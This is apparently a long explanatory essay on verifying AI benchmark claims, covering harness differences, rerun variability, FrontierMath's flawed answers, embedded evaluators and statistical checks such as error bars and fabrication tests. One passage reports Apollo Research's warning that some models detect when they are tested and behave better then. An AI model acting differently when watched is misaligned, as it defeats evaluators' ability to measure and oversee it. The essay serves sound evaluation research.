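| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

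OpenAI had argued for these two settings a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Turning on the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says its settings match the way people actually use its models. ARC Prize says a shared interface makes comparisons between companies fair, and that a future general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface.

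It is hard to fault either position, as long as nobody mixes the two kinds of score.

A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely. TNW, which had also printed it, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize's results may also explain why OpenAI's figure rose from 98.6% in its draft for journalists to 99.9%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six settings. That switch added 1.3 points, far less than the 36 points that the choice of harness added at maximum effort.

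### What the page alone would have shown

| Case | GRIM | Error bars | Pattern tests | Comparison with other versions or documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, bar exam | no, a percentile is not a count | no | no | partly, since the original study had no percentile |
| Reflection 70B | no, it would query only GPQA | no | no | no |
| o3, FrontierMath | no, "over 25%" is too vague | no | no | partly, since OpenAI also gave a lower score |
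| IQuest-Coder | no, 407 of 500 is possible | no, but they cast doubt on its lead | no | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | no, the score is not a count | no | no | yes, since the two models used different harnesses |

GRIM and the pattern tests would have caught none of the five cases. The pattern tests were unlikely to catch them because each case involves only one score or a handful. Comparing documents works better. In Astra's case, a reader could have learned exactly what to look for from OpenAI's own July post.

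These cases are a biased sample, though, because they are famous for the large gaps that someone with access found. An impossible percentage is usually corrected quietly, if anyone notices it, and a rerun that matches the developer's score rarely makes the news. The table therefore can't show how often each method finds an error in an ordinary system card.

The five cases also differ in what was wrong. Reflection's and IQuest-Coder's scores were false even for the set-ups their developers described. The scores for o3 and Astra seem to have been correct for particular set-ups, but readers wrongly applied them to different ones.

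### Why two honest runs can disagree

A rerun that gives a different score doesn't automatically show that the developer was wrong. Epoch AI studied the choices that affect scores, and The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports how large the effects can be:

| What changed | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | one model on GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% |
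| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | about 80% to below 40% |
| Interface to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points |

Some hosting companies cut answers short, return empty ones or ignore settings. They tend to make more of these mistakes with new models, so reruns are least reliable in the days after a release, when people most want them. A tester who got 40% for GLM-4.6 and accused its developer of inflating the score would have been wrong, because the hosting company caused the low result.

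Sometimes the developer and the tester don't even use the same tasks. Because of technical problems, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Suppose a model solves 70% of those 477 tasks, or 334. Its score on the full test would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. So an outsider who runs all 500 and gets 67% has not contradicted the developer's 70%.

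Chance also affects scores, especially on small tests. On the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 85% from a single run has a standard error of 5.6 points by the simple formula, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 8 points. By that measure, a gap of 15 points would be unremarkable. The formula overstates the noise when both runs use the same problems, because a model solves some of them every time and others never. Several runs by each side would show how large the overstatement is.

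### Versions, cost and secrecy

Outsiders can't rerun a test on a model they can't access. OpenAI never released the version of o3 for which it reported a 25% score on FrontierMath. Private access solves this problem only if testers can confirm which model is answering. Artificial Analysis had private access to Reflection 70B but couldn't confirm this.

Cost is another obstacle. The 12 ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra cost about $359,000 in total. ARC Prize gives no standard errors for them, but the standard-harness scores are erratic enough to need them. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Running everything five times would have cost nearly $1.8 million. According to Marcus, ARC Prize spent over $50,000 trying to test o3 at high effort in 2025 and got results on fewer than half of the tasks.

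Tests for dangerous capabilities are even harder to rerun, because developers have good reason to keep the questions secret. Developers invite outsiders to run some of these tests, but the outsiders often get limited time, information and access to the model, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union asks for "appropriate" access in its code of practice for AI developers but doesn't define the term.

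One possible remedy is to keep both the test and the model private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that does this by running the tests inside cryptographically secure environments. This could prevent developers from training on the questions, although someone would still have to check that the questions were good.

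A faithful rerun can also repeat a misleading result. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. If a dangerous tendency does not appear in the developer's test for this reason, it may not appear in an identical test run by someone else. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their inner workings.

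### When the test itself is wrong: FrontierMath

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The notice, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, said that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but would have people check them. On 12 June it released a corrected version:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
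|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and Epoch had run the test on many models. Rerunning the test could not have fixed the scores, because every run used the same faulty problems. Epoch's 10% score for o3 and OpenAI's 25% both predate the corrections.

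Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the audit and the rankings stayed broadly similar, as we would expect if the errors had lowered every model's score. Readers who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore misled less than those who used it to judge how much mathematics a model could do.

A faulty answer key can help an investigator detect leaked answers. If the official answer is wrong for a third of the problems, a model that solves every problem correctly will score only about 67%. A model that scored 80% must have given some of the wrong official answers, which would suggest that it had seen them. Few other paper checks can detect a leak, but this one works only after someone has audited the test.

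Leaks are a reasonable worry with FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch held back. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but Epoch can check whether OpenAI's models have an unfair advantage by comparing their scores on those 50 questions with their scores on the other 250. If they do, they should score lower on the 50. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly eight points, so the comparison would miss most advantages smaller than about 15 points.

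### Why access alone is not evidence

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. This would remove some of the obstacles above and let evaluators examine models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents. But the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning, because an announcement that evaluators had full access for a month doesn't show what they tested or found.

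Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what a developer claims, what someone actually tested, and whether the two match. GPT-4's bar exam result fails on the last question because the test produced a score, while OpenAI claimed a rank among prospective lawyers. More access to GPT-4 would not have fixed that mismatch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This is a good rule because an evaluator who starts from a stated claim can't easily switch to a more convenient one after seeing the data.

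Evaluators also need to be free to publish unfavorable findings. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask for full editorial control, disclosure of methods and of the terms of access, and no payment that depends on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the Forum's detailed standard for independence still leaves large gaps. In an invented example, an evaluator receives a job offer from the company he is assessing. He fears that he would lose the job and any future invitations if he wrote a critical report, so the company can influence him without asking for anything.

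No contract can entirely remove that pressure, since a company can always choose someone else next time. But evaluators don't always give in to it. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling the model the best they had tested, but ARC Prize published the 62.7% the same day and declined to call Astra a general intelligence.

Embedding several evaluators in each company, another request in the letter, would make the problem easier to detect. If all the evaluators published every result, readers could see whether those who depend on future invitations consistently reported better results than those who don't.

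## Whether reports print enough to recompute error bars

The strength of the first two views depends on whether developers print enough to show how precise their scores are. To calculate a margin of error or a p-value, a reader needs the number of items, the number of runs, and any grouping of related items, such as ten questions about one passage of text. A reader who has all three can recompute much of the statistics. Otherwise, the reader needs the item-level results, which show which items the model got right in each run, leaving the fourth view as the default.

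### Small tests and extreme scores

The simple formula gives a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. Such an interval should contain the long-run score in 95% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 40 of Epoch AI's 41 private FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, a score of 97.6%. The standard error is 2.4 points, so the interval runs from 92.8% to 102.3%, past the maximum possible score of 100%. The formula does even worse with a perfect score, for which it gives a standard error of zero.

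Developers have published error bars that extend above 100%, the highest possible rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 a harmless rate of 99.96% (± 0.07%) on requests about child safety, so the top of the range is 100.03%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the simple formula on simulated tests, where they knew the model's true score. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. For a single model they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every long-run score that could plausibly have produced the measured one, and it uses the noise that goes with each of those scores rather than with the measured score. For a proportion p from n attempts, with z = 1.96,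 its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is about 87% to 99.6% for Astra's 40 out of 41 and about 69% to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 out of 41. It also gives a usable upper limit when the observed rate is zero, which matters for danger tests.

### Related items

Both formulas assume that the items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper written at Anthropic, explains how to correct for groups of related items, or *clusters*. The correction includes a term for every pair of items in the same cluster. A pair adds to the standard error if the model does better than its average on both items, or worse on both. If the model always gets the items in a cluster all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single item.

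The size of the correction varies a lot between tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and correcting for clustering tripled the standard error for one of Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only 10%. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled the standard error.

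A reader who knows only the number of clusters can work out the largest possible standard error. If every cluster has ten items, the true standard error is at most sqrt(10), or about 3.2, times the simple one. A more exact figure requires the item-level results.

Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found the standard errors from typical evaluation software to be 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

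### Two models on the same items

Astra solved six more problems than Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4. Whether that difference is significant depends on the method:

| Method | Information needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | both scores, number of problems | 0.02 |
| Fisher's exact test | both scores, number of problems | 0.057 |
| Paired test, if Sol also failed the problem that Astra failed | results for each problem | 0.031 |
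| Paired test, if Sol solved the problem that Astra failed | results for each problem | 0.070 |

The simple formula is unreliable here for the reasons above. Fisher's exact test starts from the two models' eight failures. If the models were equally good, those failures would be distributed at random among the 82 attempts, and one model or the other would have at least seven of them about 5.7% of the time.

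Fisher's test is convenient for readers of system cards because it needs only the totals, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that it is too cautious with small samples. They prefer a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely. For these two scores, it gives a 98.5% probability that Astra is the better model.

A paired test ignores the problems on which the two models had the same result. If Astra solved everything that Sol did, plus six more, the models differ on six problems, all solved by Astra. The p-value is then the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. If Sol instead solved the one problem that Astra failed, the models differ on eight problems, seven solved by Astra and one by Sol, and the p-value is 0.070. These are the only two possibilities, so whether the result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depends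 on whether Sol solved that one problem, which only the item-level results can show.

All these calculations assume one run per model, chosen in advance. Forlini quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's launch page: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If OpenAI ran several effort levels and printed the best score, none of the four p-values is strictly right.

Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because models tend to find the same items hard. If the two models' results have a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap is

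sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Miller asks developers to print the correlation for each pair of models, which would let readers do an approximate paired test without seeing any individual results.

(The paper has a slip at this point. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. The mistake carries over into the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. To detect a three-point gap 80% of the time, a test would need 969 questions with the first figure and 727 with the second. Either is far more than 41.)

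### These items or the wider skill

A margin of error can describe uncertainty about either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact items in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the similar items the test could have contained.

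If Astra solved the same 40 of 41 FrontierMath problems in every run, its benchmark accuracy would be 97.6% with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 87% to 99.6%, because another 41 problems of the same kind might have included more that it couldn't solve.

Extra runs reduce only one of the two sources of error. If the model takes a test of n items K times, the variance of its score is

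(variation in difficulty between items + noise in each answer / K) / n.

The standard error of benchmark accuracy depends only on the noise, which averages out towards zero as the number of runs grows. The standard error of generalized accuracy also depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, so the variance in difficulty is 1/12 and the variance of the noise in a single run is 1/6 on average. With 66 items and 15 runs, as in Anthropic's use of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard error would be 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.8 points for generalized accuracy.

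Treating all 990 attempts as independent, the simple formula gives 1.6 points, which is not the correct standard error for either question. Miller warns against pooling attempts like this. Yet the standard errors that Anthropic printed for Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the Fable 5.1 card, 1.6 to 2 points, are consistent with pooling, which gives 1.6 points for the models with 990 attempts and 1.9 for Mythos 5.1, which had 660. For Terminal-Bench-Science, the same card gives a larger standard error that includes variation from the choice of tasks, so the standard errors for the two benchmarks may measure different things.

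NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, says that among 22 models tested on GPQA Diamond, a science test, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic questions, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, but the two averages alone don't show this.

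Keller and colleagues favour a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, and it also needs item-level results.

Which error a checker should use depends on the claim. A checker who reruns a developer's test on the same items and gets a different score should use the smaller error, the one for benchmark accuracy, to decide whether the two scores conflict. A checker testing a claim that one model is better at mathematics than another should use the larger error.

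### Working backwards from a printed margin

If a report gives a score and a margin of error but no sample size, a reader can usually recover the sample size. Rearranging the simple formula for a 95% margin m gives

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / m².

(Statistical software often divides by n − 1 instead of n when it calculates the margin, which adds one to the answer.)

In one test in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card, for example, a simulated user talks to the model about suicide or self-harm over several turns. The score is the share of conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the test both through its developer API and with the standing instructions from its claude.ai website. The card gives seven scores with margins of error but not the number of conversations.

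| Model | Setting | Score | Margin | Conversations implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | API | 58% | ±14 | 46–52 |
| Opus 4.8 | claude.ai | 78% | ±12 | 44–50 |
| Opus 4.7 | API | 44% | ±14 | 47–52 |
| Opus 4.7 | claude.ai | 72% | ±13 | 44–50 |
| Mythos Preview | API | 54% | ±14 | 47–53 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | API | 70% | ±13 | 46–52 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | claude.ai | 82% | ±11 | 44–52 |

The ranges allow for rounding of the margins. If all seven scores come from the same number of conversations, that number is between 47 and 50, and GRIM narrows it to 50. A score of 58% is impossible with 47 or 49 conversations, and 78% is impossible with 48, while 50 can produce all seven scores.

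This also shows what the margins represent, even though the tables don't give a confidence level. If each margin were one standard error, the sample size would be about 13 conversations, and no sample size near 13 could produce the percentages in the tables.

The calculation can't recover how the conversations were grouped. Anthropic says the rates average results with and without *thinking*, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The 50 conversations could therefore be 25 scenarios, each used twice, in which case the true margins of error may be wider.

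With 50 conversations per score, a reader can check Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8 showed "a significant quantitative improvement" on claude.ai compared with the API. The counts would be 39 and 29 out of 50. The simple formula gives a p-value of 0.03 and Fisher's exact test gives 0.053, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The improvement was large, and Anthropic may have meant only that by "significant".

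The printed margins are enough to check another statement without recovering the sample size. In conversations about child safety on the API, Opus 4.8 scored 91% (± 4%) and Opus 4.7 scored 83% (± 6%). Anthropic calls this improvement "within the margin of error", presumably because the two intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals don't establish that a difference is insignificant. The margin for the gap between two independent scores is sqrt(4² + 6²), or 7.2 points, and the gap is 8, which is close enough that rounding could change the conclusion. If Anthropic made a mistake here, it understated its own new model's improvement.

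When a report prints both a margin and a sample size, the same calculation tests whether they agree. Miller's paper includes a pair that don't, in a table of invented scores. A fictional model gets 83.6% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, with a standard error of 3.2 points. That standard error implies about 134 questions, while 164 questions would give 2.9 points. The mistake is harmless here because the scores are invented, but a reader could find the same mistake in a real report within a minute.

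An error bar that implies a smaller sample than the report states may be a sign of good practice, because correcting for clustered questions widens the error bar. The clustered standard error for DROP, for instance, would imply about 1,030 questions instead of 9,622. An implied sample larger than the number of questions multiplied by the number of runs is harder to explain, though partial-credit scoring can cause it, because partial-credit scores often vary less than pass-or-fail scores.

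### What current system cards disclose

Even a single report may give item counts for some tests and not others. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card gives error margins but no item counts for its tests of harmful requests. It does give counts for its hacking tests: 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, 41 software weaknesses with three trials each in ExploitBench, and 50 categories of Firefox crashes with five trials each.

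In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 turned a browser crash into a working attack in 22 of 250 trials (8.8%). The margin of error is 3.5 points if the trials were independent, and 7.9 points if the five trials in each category always had the same outcome. Even 7.9 might be too small, because the model could choose which crashes to develop, so trials from different categories could have used the same bug.

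OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a card for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, is also fairly open about the size of its danger tests. It says one biology test has 350 questions and three others have 108, 60 and 156, with the 156 made up of three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. It also says that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in the hacking test CVE-Bench because of technical problems.

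Reports often omit the number of runs, which seems to matter for interpreting the scores. Sol got 44.14% on the test with 108 questions. One or two runs can't produce that figure, but three can, with 143 correct answers out of 324. On a set of 63 hacking challenges, Sol scored 97.06%, which would take at least 20 runs if it is a plain success rate. But 33 out of 34 also gives 97.06%, and CVE-Bench, the next test in the card, has 34 challenges. That could be a coincidence, since OpenAI may have used many runs or a scoring rule that doesn't produce simple fractions. OpenAI could settle the question by stating the number of runs and the scoring rule.

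OpenAI repeatedly describes models as comparable in its safety tests because there was "no statistically significant difference". The text includes neither the name of the statistical test nor the number of conversations, so readers can't recompute the p-values. OpenAI also says that Luna's slightly worse result on extremist images "has low statistical significance", which could mean that the difference was barely significant or not significant at all.

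One table in the same card does contain item-level results. OpenAI tested five models on 13 simulated attacks on computer networks and printed a pass or a fail for each. The pass rate was 92.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 83.3% for the new Sol, a difference of nine points. Sol has no result for one scenario, and on the 12 that both models attempted, they differ only on Firewall Evasion.

Even that difference may be luck, because a pass means at least one success in 16 trials, and a model that succeeds in 5% of trials will pass about 56% of the time. On Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed, GPT-5.5 Thinking passed and Sol failed. The number of successes out of 16 would have been much more informative than pass or fail.

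A more serious omission in the Astra card, which the Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy pointed out to Forlini, is the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. With 50 items, Astra's 4.2% and Sol's 12.2% would be about two failures against six, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.27. With 500 items, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. OpenAI's test is probably large enough, but readers cannot check that from the card.

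### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, would fix some of this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies and elsewhere, then set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

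Two of the criteria bear directly on error bars:

- *Items.* The report must state how many items the model faced. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the original number and an explanation of how the developer chose the items.
- *Uncertainty.* The report must give a standard error, a confidence interval or a similar measure, and any interval needs its confidence level. Full credit requires the number of runs.

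These demands are modest. The standard's sample wording for the second fills two lines and gives the number of full runs (ten), the mean (47.3%) and the 95% interval (42.1% to 52.5%).

STREAM accepts an interval for either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy and doesn't require the developer to say which it is. Elsewhere, McCaslin and colleagues give the invented score in that example a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, two standard errors come to 2 × 8.2 / sqrt(10), or 5.2 points, which matches the printed margin. The interval would then describe benchmark accuracy only, and enough runs could shrink it almost to zero however few questions the test had. If the test has 48 questions, as in another of STREAM's examples, the margin for generalized accuracy would be about nine points under Miller's assumption about difficulty.

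It also doesn't require a card to report how the items are grouped, or anything that would allow a paired comparison. A card could fully meet both criteria without giving readers enough information to tell whether Astra's lead over Sol has a p-value of 0.031 or 0.070.

The calculations are not an obstacle. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that uses decades-old methods to do paired and clustered comparisons directly from the output of two common evaluation programs. The library needs a result for each item, which developers could publish without revealing the questions. A table with each item's number, its count of successes, and a label for any group it belongs to would be enough.

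## Whether invented or hand-picked results can be recognised by their digits or spread

People are bad at imitating the chance variation in real measurements. When they make up data, they tend to favour some digits over others and to make the results too similar. Investigators have tests for both habits. Each test compares the published numbers with the pattern expected in genuine data, so if that pattern is wrong for the kind of data being checked, the test can flag genuine results as suspicious. The patterns expected in laboratory counts and drug trials mostly don't apply to benchmark scores.

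### Benford's law

In many large collections of numbers, such as river lengths or town populations, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit d as

log10(1 + 1/d).

One way to see why is to imagine a town that grows by the same percentage each year. It has to double to get from 1,000 people to 2,000, but needs only another 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000. Its population therefore begins with 1 for much longer than it begins with 9.

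Benford's Law suits only some kinds of data. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) recommends using it on numbers that span several orders of magnitude, with many small values and a few large ones, and preferably on at least 200 of them. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) puts the minimum at 250. Eckhartt and Ruxton's examples of unsuitable data include the survival probability of polar bears, which is a proportion, like a benchmark score.

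Even with suitable data, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Eckhartt and Ruxton tested five sets of measurements of animal behaviour. The two from retracted papers failed their main test and the other three passed. But the retracted sets had 1,063 and 1,436 numbers, while the others had between 106 and 316. A deviation as large as the one in the first retracted set would not have been significant in any of the three smaller sets. (The results also contain an inconsistency. By the paper's own formulas, one statistic should be the square of another, but the printed pairs, such as 12.53 and −1.44, don't match. Eckhartt and Ruxton probably divided by a variance where they should have used a standard deviation, which would explain all five mismatches.)

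Benchmark scores can depart from Benford's law without any misconduct. All five scores that OpenAI reported for FrontierMath Tier 4 begin with 7, 8 or 9 because the models solved most of the problems. If Benford's law applied, five independent numbers would all begin with one of those digits about once in 11,000 times.

Numbers invented by a language model might also pass the test. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that the digits in a large body of training text follow Benford's law closely. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and in one model's wrong answers the first incorrect digit followed Benford's law closely. Shao and colleagues studied arithmetic mistakes, so it is only a guess that models would do the same when they make up data.

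### Final digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise, so in a large sample each digit should appear there about equally often. *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, a guide from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), gives the example of a radioactivity count of 5,179, which might be 5,118 or 5,134 if repeated. In one ORI case, a researcher's notebook contained both real and invented counts, and only the invented counts had significantly uneven final digits.

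The usual test has three steps:

1. Count how often each final digit appears, and divide the number of observations by ten to get the expected count.
2. For each digit, square the difference between the two counts and divide by the expected count.
3. Add up the ten results. If all digits are equally likely, the total exceeds 16.9 only about 5% of the time.

Investigators can get even this simple test wrong. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) identified a mistake in an earlier paper, which had reported that the final digits of 610 test statistics in the journal *Nature* were significantly uneven (p < 0.0005), a result that suggested rounding errors. The earlier paper's test assumed a continuous range from 0 to 9, as if a final digit could be 2.68. The correct calculation gives a test statistic of 6.5 and a p-value of 0.69, so there was no evidence of a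 problem with the digits. The mistaken finding had attracted press coverage and contributed to new guidelines for *Nature*'s family of journals.

The number of items in a benchmark determines which final digits its scores can have. With 500 items and one run, each item is worth 0.2 points, so a score with one decimal place can end only in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. If a checker collects 50 honest scores of this kind, the total in step 3 will be at least 50. A total that high would occur about once in 10 million times if all digits were equally likely.

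A checker could adjust the expected counts to allow for this. But that requires knowing the number of items, and anyone who knows it can check each score with GRIM instead. Scores from about 1,000 attempts or more can end in any digit, but a system card rarely contains enough of them for a useful test.

Neither digit test can detect selective reporting, because the best of ten real scores still has the digits of a real score.

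Digit tests also did badly when *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared them directly with tests of the spread. Participants invented 28 data sets for the Stroop task, an experiment in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and the researchers tried to tell these apart from 21 presumably genuine ones. Digit analysis did no better than chance, while tests of the spread did much better.

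### Results that are too alike

*Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) tested the results of two social psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters, for too little variance, starting from only the averages and standard deviations in their papers.

Sanna had reported that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people went up to a theatre's stage, down to its orchestra pit or stayed where they were, and then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The groups' averages were very different, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams. Yet their standard deviations were 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65. Simonsohn tested whether these were too similar:

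1. The standard deviation of the three standard deviations is 0.54.
2. In a group of n people, a standard deviation has a standard error of about SD/sqrt(2n), here 25.11/sqrt(30) = 4.58. The three values therefore differ by only 0.12 standard errors, when honest data would typically give about 0.9.
3. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming that the true spread was identical in all three groups. This favours the researcher, since true values can't be more alike than identical. Only 1.3% of the simulations were as uniform as the real paper.
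4. He did the same for the paper's other two experiments and averaged the results. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers were as uniform as Sanna's.

The honest value in step 2 is easy to get wrong. Crone and Green mistakenly write in their review that it should be near zero, which would make Sanna's figures look almost perfect.

In the Smeesters paper, the averages were too similar. Smeesters gave 12 groups a 20-question quiz and predicted that six would do well and six badly. The averages of the first six ranged from 11.43 to 12.07, and those of the other six from 9.07 to 9.78. With about 14 people in each group, only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this close together.

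Simonsohn then tried to explain the patterns innocently. Other researchers who had run similar experiments got much more varied standard deviations than Sanna, while other papers by Sanna had the same anomaly. He also obtained raw data from both men, which ruled out typing errors and revealed further oddities. In one of Smeesters's studies, people had said how much they would pay for T-shirts. In real studies of this kind, people favour round prices, so far more than a fifth of the answers are multiples of five. In Smeesters's data, the share was about a fifth, as if the digits were random. A standard final-digit test would have treated the real data as suspicious and Smeesters's as normal. (Both men resigned after university investigations.)

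### Trials with improbable groups

John Carlisle, a doctor at Torbay Hospital in England, applied a similar idea to medicine on a far larger scale. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, and the paper usually includes a table of each group's average age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. Chance should make these averages differ by a predictable amount. Carlisle used the averages, standard deviations and group sizes to calculate a p-value for each trial. Values near opposite ends of the scale mean that the groups were too similar or too different, respectively.

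In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle reported the results for 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance alone, 10% of the p-values would be within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The figure was 15.2% for unretracted trials and 43% for the 72 retracted ones. At a stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged eight retracted trials, seven of them by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, and 82 of the 5,015 others. Carlisle listed fraud as one possible cause, along with honest error, correlated measurements and allocation methods that deliberately balance the groups.

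The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated the 11 of its own trials that Carlisle had found suspicious. According to CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted*, Carlisle was wrong about five, and five more contained errors of terminology. Relias Media's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial* quotes the journal's editors, who explained that the authors had confused standard errors with standard deviations. In a group of 100 people, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so swapping them makes ordinary differences look ten times too large or too small. In the last trial, a famous study of the Mediterranean diet, one site had put members of the same household into the same group, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The journal found no fraud in any of the 11, but Carlisle's check of printed tables had led it to six papers that needed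 correcting.

How often such a test raises a false alarm depends on the data. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, simulated 500 trials of each of several kinds. He compared the existing test, which checks whether a trial's p-values are evenly distributed, with a new one of his own:

| Simulated trials | Flagged by existing test | Flagged by Barnett's test |
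|---|---|---|
| Honest, continuous data, little rounding | 6.0% | 0% |
| Honest, strongly correlated data | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Honest, heavily rounded data | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Honest, yes/no data from small groups | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest, skewed data | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Groups too similar, half the values copied | 95.0% | 16.0% |

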